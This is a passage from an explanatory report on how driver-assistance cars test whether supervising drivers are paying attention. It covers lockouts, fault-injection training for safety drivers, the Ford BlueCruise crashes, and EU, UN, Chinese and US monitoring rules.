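The camera also has to see the driver's eyes. In the Autopilot study, trained reviewers could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of first-stage alerts, often because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. An infrared camera would do better in the dark. When the eyes are still hidden, the car will penalise some attentive drivers if it counts that as a fail, and will lose the benefit of the camera if it counts that as a pass.

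### Whether lockouts deter inattention

Templeton wanted to withdraw the feature from drivers who kept failing. The Autopilot study offers some support for penalties, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout effective deterrents, especially for people prone to long lapses. But every driver faced the same penalty, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from the penalty rather than from the reminders or growing familiarity with the car. The driver with 12 lockouts in the month did respond faster over time, but a penalty incurred that often is not a strong deterrent.

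Some drivers may not have understood the penalty. Three of the four who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them tried within two seconds at least once. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the alerts began. Some may have thought they were already doing what the car required, although others may have been resting a hand there while doing something else.

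Drivers also mainly learn from lockouts how to avoid them. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts far more. Drivers therefore have a strong reason to respond before a lockout, but little reason to watch the road between reminders. This fits the results, in which escalations fell while first-stage alerts rose. A harsher lockout at the same stage would probably strengthen the habit of responding to reminders without watching the road between them.

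Mueller and colleagues suggest that the car could instead consider how often a driver has triggered reminders during the trip and how far those reminders escalated. This would penalise drivers who let their attention lapse repeatedly but always respond in time. It would also penalise attentive drivers who hold the wheel too lightly, unless the car had a better sensor. The drivers received an average of 276 alerts each during the month, so if even one alert in 1,000 led to an undeserved lockout, a typical driver would get one every three or four months.

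Resentment can also lead people to defeat a test. The NTSB's Sugar Valley report says that train drivers often tampered with older alerters because the devices were intrusive or interfered with their work. It gives no figures, but its explanation suggests that interrupting people too often can lead to tampering even without a harsh penalty. Car owners can also stop using the feature, and a lockout has the same effect for one trip. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because by the second half of the Volvo study all three groups spent less time on distracting activities when driving manually than with Pilot Assist, though the gap was small in group A.

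A company can offer its safety drivers a break or retraining instead of a lockout, which gives them less reason to resent the test. It can also review video from a random sample of passed tests to find drivers who respond on time while looking at something else.

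## Where these tests are used and what the rules require

Industry guidance recommends using deliberate faults to train safety drivers, but only away from public roads. Consumer cars check attention mainly by monitoring the driver's hands and eyes, and the rules that applied to them at the end of 2026 required little more.

### Training safety drivers with faults

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE, publishes voluntary guidance on choosing, training and overseeing the safety drivers of Level 4 and Level 5 test vehicles. AVSC (2019) recommends beginning with classroom lessons and manual driving, then putting drivers through these exercises on a closed course:

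1. The driver supervises the car in scripted scenes with actors, in which the trainers know what the automation will do.
2. In fault-injection training, the trainers create situations that the automation can't handle, so the driver has to intervene. They also run the car in a degraded state, so the driver learns to recognise one.
3. The driver practises swerving around potholes and objects that appear suddenly.
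4. Frequent exercises at random times test the driver's responses. They are also meant to make drivers notice when their own attention slips.

Drivers have to pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise a car on public roads. Refresher courses include fault injection because drivers rarely use their fault-response skills in road testing. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) does not specify how many faults a driver should face or how quickly they must respond, so two companies could follow it and hold their drivers to very different standards.

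Trainers can use much larger faults on a closed course than anyone could justify in traffic, because a wide track has empty tarmac for the car to drift across. If a steering fault accelerates the car sideways at 1.5 metres per second squared and the driver takes two seconds to respond, the car moves 3 metres sideways before the driver reacts. It moves another 1.5 metres while the driver corrects it at 3 metres per second squared. In the lane described earlier, with 0.85 metres to spare, the car would have crossed the whole of the next lane.

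However, drivers on a training course expect faults, and a short exercise can't reproduce the third hour of an uneventful shift. Passing the exercise shows that a driver can recognise and correct a fault, but it is much weaker evidence that they will be watching when a real one occurs.

AVSC's guidance states, "Fault-injection evaluations should never be conducted on public roads." It doesn't discuss small drifts specifically, but this rule appears to prohibit Templeton's proposal to use them to test safety drivers at work. Waymo's cognitive tasks would be acceptable because they don't change how the car drives.

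For public roads, AVSC recommends driver monitoring that warns the driver in real time. If the system can't do that, AVSC says the company should periodically review the recordings, which Uber seldom did before the Tempe crash. AVSC also recommends a 15-minute break every two hours, a ban on personal phones, and a second person in the car during early testing.

SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), known as J3018, incorporates AVSC's guidance and also covers Level 3 prototypes, but it excludes Level 2 features. Neither document therefore covers a company testing a prototype Level 2 feature, even though its driver has much the same job.

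*Apparatus and Method for Safety Driver Training*, a European patent application by Panttila, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that injects selected faults into a vehicle while it drives itself. The system detects what the safety driver does and measures how long the response takes, a measurement that AVSC's guidance lacks. A company could use those times to compare drivers or to see whether training had helped, but the application doesn't establish that any company trains drivers this way.

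### How consumer cars check attention

The Tesla in the IIHS study measured turning force on the steering wheel. Newer monitoring detects a face, and Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* links to a June 2026 story about a $10 doll's head that fools it. GM's system monitors the driver's eyes, times responses to alerts, and may prompt the driver to accept a message on the display. Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. None of these systems tests the driver with a deliberate error or a question about the scene, either of which a doll's head would fail.

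Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in Ford's approach. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing that car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, killing the drivers of both. In each crash, the car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around a stopped vehicle, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before impact.

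The San Antonio driver kept looking away from the road, probably at the navigation system, and glanced back only briefly. The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for Ford's distraction alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone. Ford's system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in the same line of sight, so she could have used the phone without triggering an alert.

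A test that required drivers to report the stopped car would have been harder to pass with brief glances or a phone at eye level. But the NTSB thought both situations were beyond the cars' collision-avoidance systems, so BlueCruise had probably not detected a hazard it could respond to. The cars could therefore have tested these drivers only earlier in their trips, on vehicles the cars had detected.

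### The EU's distraction warning

Since July 7, 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has had to carry a system that warns distracted drivers, Carscoops reported. The requirement had applied to new types of vehicle since 2024, according to the Council of the European Union (2023).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) contains the technical rules, which mostly cover drivers looking down. The car must warn a driver who looks at the lower part of the cabin for too long. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, and 6 seconds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. In difficult conditions, the limit can be up to 1.5 seconds longer. The lower part of the cabin begins 30 degrees below eye level and by default excludes the windows and a margin around them. A driver who holds a phone up in front of the windscreen may therefore get no warning.

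This rule requires the car to monitor the driver and remind them to pay attention. The driver can end the warning just by looking up, without having to show that they understand what is happening on the road. Manufacturers may add warnings for cognitive distraction but don't have to.

The Tempe operator looked down about six seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at roughly 40 mph. Under the 3.5-second limit, a warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact. Supervising drivers in Merat and Jamson's simulator study took 2.4 seconds to react, so she might have braked just before the collision, or not at all.

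The approval test is easier than real driving. It needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair, so a car can pass without its camera being tested on a driver in sunglasses. Drivers can turn the warnings off until they next start the car.

Supervising drivers may not get these warnings at all. The car can switch the system off while another system controls both steering and speed, provided that the other system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. A version of the EU rule is also spreading beyond Europe. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in March 2026 as Regulation 183, based on the proposal in UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

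### UN Regulation 171

Level 2 systems have their own rules in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The car has to monitor both hands and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h and ignores every alert, the original version of the regulation sets these limits:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
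| 8 seconds | Made the request more intense, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begun its emergency response, which brings it to a stop |

At 70 mph, the car covers about 560 metres in those 18 seconds. Manufacturers can design the system to act sooner. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the first request is due after five seconds, or after ten if the camera shows that the driver is watching the road.

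The regulation requires the system to observe the driver first and then require a response. Depending on the alert, the driver has to put a hand on the wheel, look back at the road or take over the driving. None of these responses proves that the driver understands the situation, and the regulation's introduction states that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

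A look at the road has to last at least 0.2 seconds to count. If every such glance reset the timer, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without an alert. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away but does not specify how. It is also more lenient about lockouts than Autopilot was in the IIHS study. Under the regulation, the car must lock the driver out for the rest of the trip if prolonged inattention triggers more than one emergency response, whereas Autopilot locked drivers out the first time they ignored the full series of alerts.

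Later amendments allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that the forum adopted these amendments, called the 02 series, in June 2026.

ETSC objects that a driver who is looking towards the road isn't necessarily ready to act, and Volvo's track experiments found the same. The objection matters more once drivers can let go of the wheel, because the car then relies more on gaze. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) records that Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring rules but worried that hands-off driving brought these systems too close to full automation. China's delegate asked whether anyone had checked that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair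 of the task force didn't answer that question, replying instead that each new version added uses for the technology and wasn't meant to fix safety problems. The task force has since decided to pause its work until it receives new proposals and feedback, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

### China and the United States

China approved a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In China, 70% of new passenger cars have such a system, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the standard applies to systems that keep the car in one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route.

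Gasgoo reported that the draft required the car to check continuously for hands off the wheel and eyes off the road, and to escalate its alerts after set times, which the news reports do not give. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released, Clarifying Driver Responsibility* (2026) describes a lockout for a specified period if the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away too many times, or if inattention triggers the car's emergency response. Counting lapses resembles what Mueller and colleagues suggested. Like the UN regulation, the draft relied on observing drivers and their responses to alerts, and the reports describe no test of drivers' understanding.

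The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB reported on the Ford crashes in March 2026. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that minimises disengagement, complacency and misuse in all new Level 2 cars. It also asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up over time, and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it. These requests are about observing drivers better, and the NTSB did not mention injected perturbations or scene questions in them. It can't compel anyone to follow the requests. Ford said it would give them "serious consideration", according to Shepardson.

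NHTSA can force recalls. It told Shepardson that it had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, and its investigation of Tesla's feature in poor visibility could end in a recall. Through such investigations, NHTSA can penalise manufacturers for a poor attention check after crashes, but the investigations don't set a limit in advance on how long a driver may look away.

### Whether the rules allow a deliberate drift

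UN Regulation 171 has no lane-keeping rule on deliberate errors, so whether it allows them has to be inferred. Templeton's bolder test, in which the car goes a few inches over the line, almost certainly breaks the rules. UNECE requires the system not to cross a lane marking unintentionally, and an intentional crossing counts as a manoeuvre if it takes the car even partly out of its lane. The driver must command the manoeuvre, confirm it or get enough notice to react, and the car must signal to other road users. A test with an announcement and a flashing indicator would no longer show whether the driver was watching.

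The car is also not allowed to begin a manoeuvre if it has detected that the driver is disengaged, so it could only run the test on drivers who already seemed attentive. The test might still catch a complacent driver whose eyes are on the road, but not one looking at a phone.

It is less clear whether the regulation allows a drift that stays inside the lane. Such a drift isn't a manoeuvre, and it could easily stay within the limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching a sideways speed of 0.25 metres per second over one second requires a jerk of only about 1 metre per second cubed. The regulation also lists adjusting the car's position in its lane as one way to keep the system controllable. But it requires the system to help keep the car in a "stable position", which is hard to reconcile with deliberate drifting. A manufacturer would probably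 need to persuade the approval authority that the test made the whole system safer, and there is little evidence for that.

Changing the following distance may be easier to defend. The regulation requires the system to aim for appropriate distances from other road users, and a gap that shrinks from 2.5 to 2 seconds could meet that requirement throughout. Drivers are also least likely to notice this test.

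The EU's distraction rule doesn't govern the car's path, so it neither permits nor forbids a deliberate drift. In the United States, a drift may be allowed because there are no detailed federal rules for Level 2 systems. But NHTSA could treat a drift that caused a crash as a safety defect, and the manufacturer would have difficulty arguing that it wasn't a defect because it was intentional.

### Whether a question about the scene counts as a distraction

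The EU's distraction rule and the UN regulation probably both allow a spoken question about a cyclist behind the car, though this too is inference. The driver can answer aloud while looking through the windows or at the mirrors, and neither rule treats a brief look of that kind as inattention.

A written question is riskier because reading it could set off the car's distraction warning. In the EU's approval test, looking too long at an infotainment display in the lower part of the cabin should trigger the warning. At motorway speed, a driver who spent four seconds reading a question there could get one. The UN regulation doesn't count the dashboard as relevant to driving either, and its limit is five seconds. These rules require a warning and don't ban the question, but a test that regularly sets off the distraction alarm would be a bad one.

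Guidance may also limit what a question can be about. UNECE wants Level 2 systems designed to keep drivers from activities that are illegal during manual driving. Talking is normally legal, so even a trivia game might be acceptable in a consumer car. For safety drivers, AVSC recommends limiting communication to the safe operation of the vehicle. A question about the cyclist would meet that standard, but the trivia games that helped tired drivers in simulators probably would not.

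The UN regulation defines disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely, which is broad enough to make scene questions relevant. A manufacturer could therefore warn a driver sooner after wrong answers, but it couldn't delay a warning after right ones, because the request to look at the road is due once the driver has looked away for five seconds.
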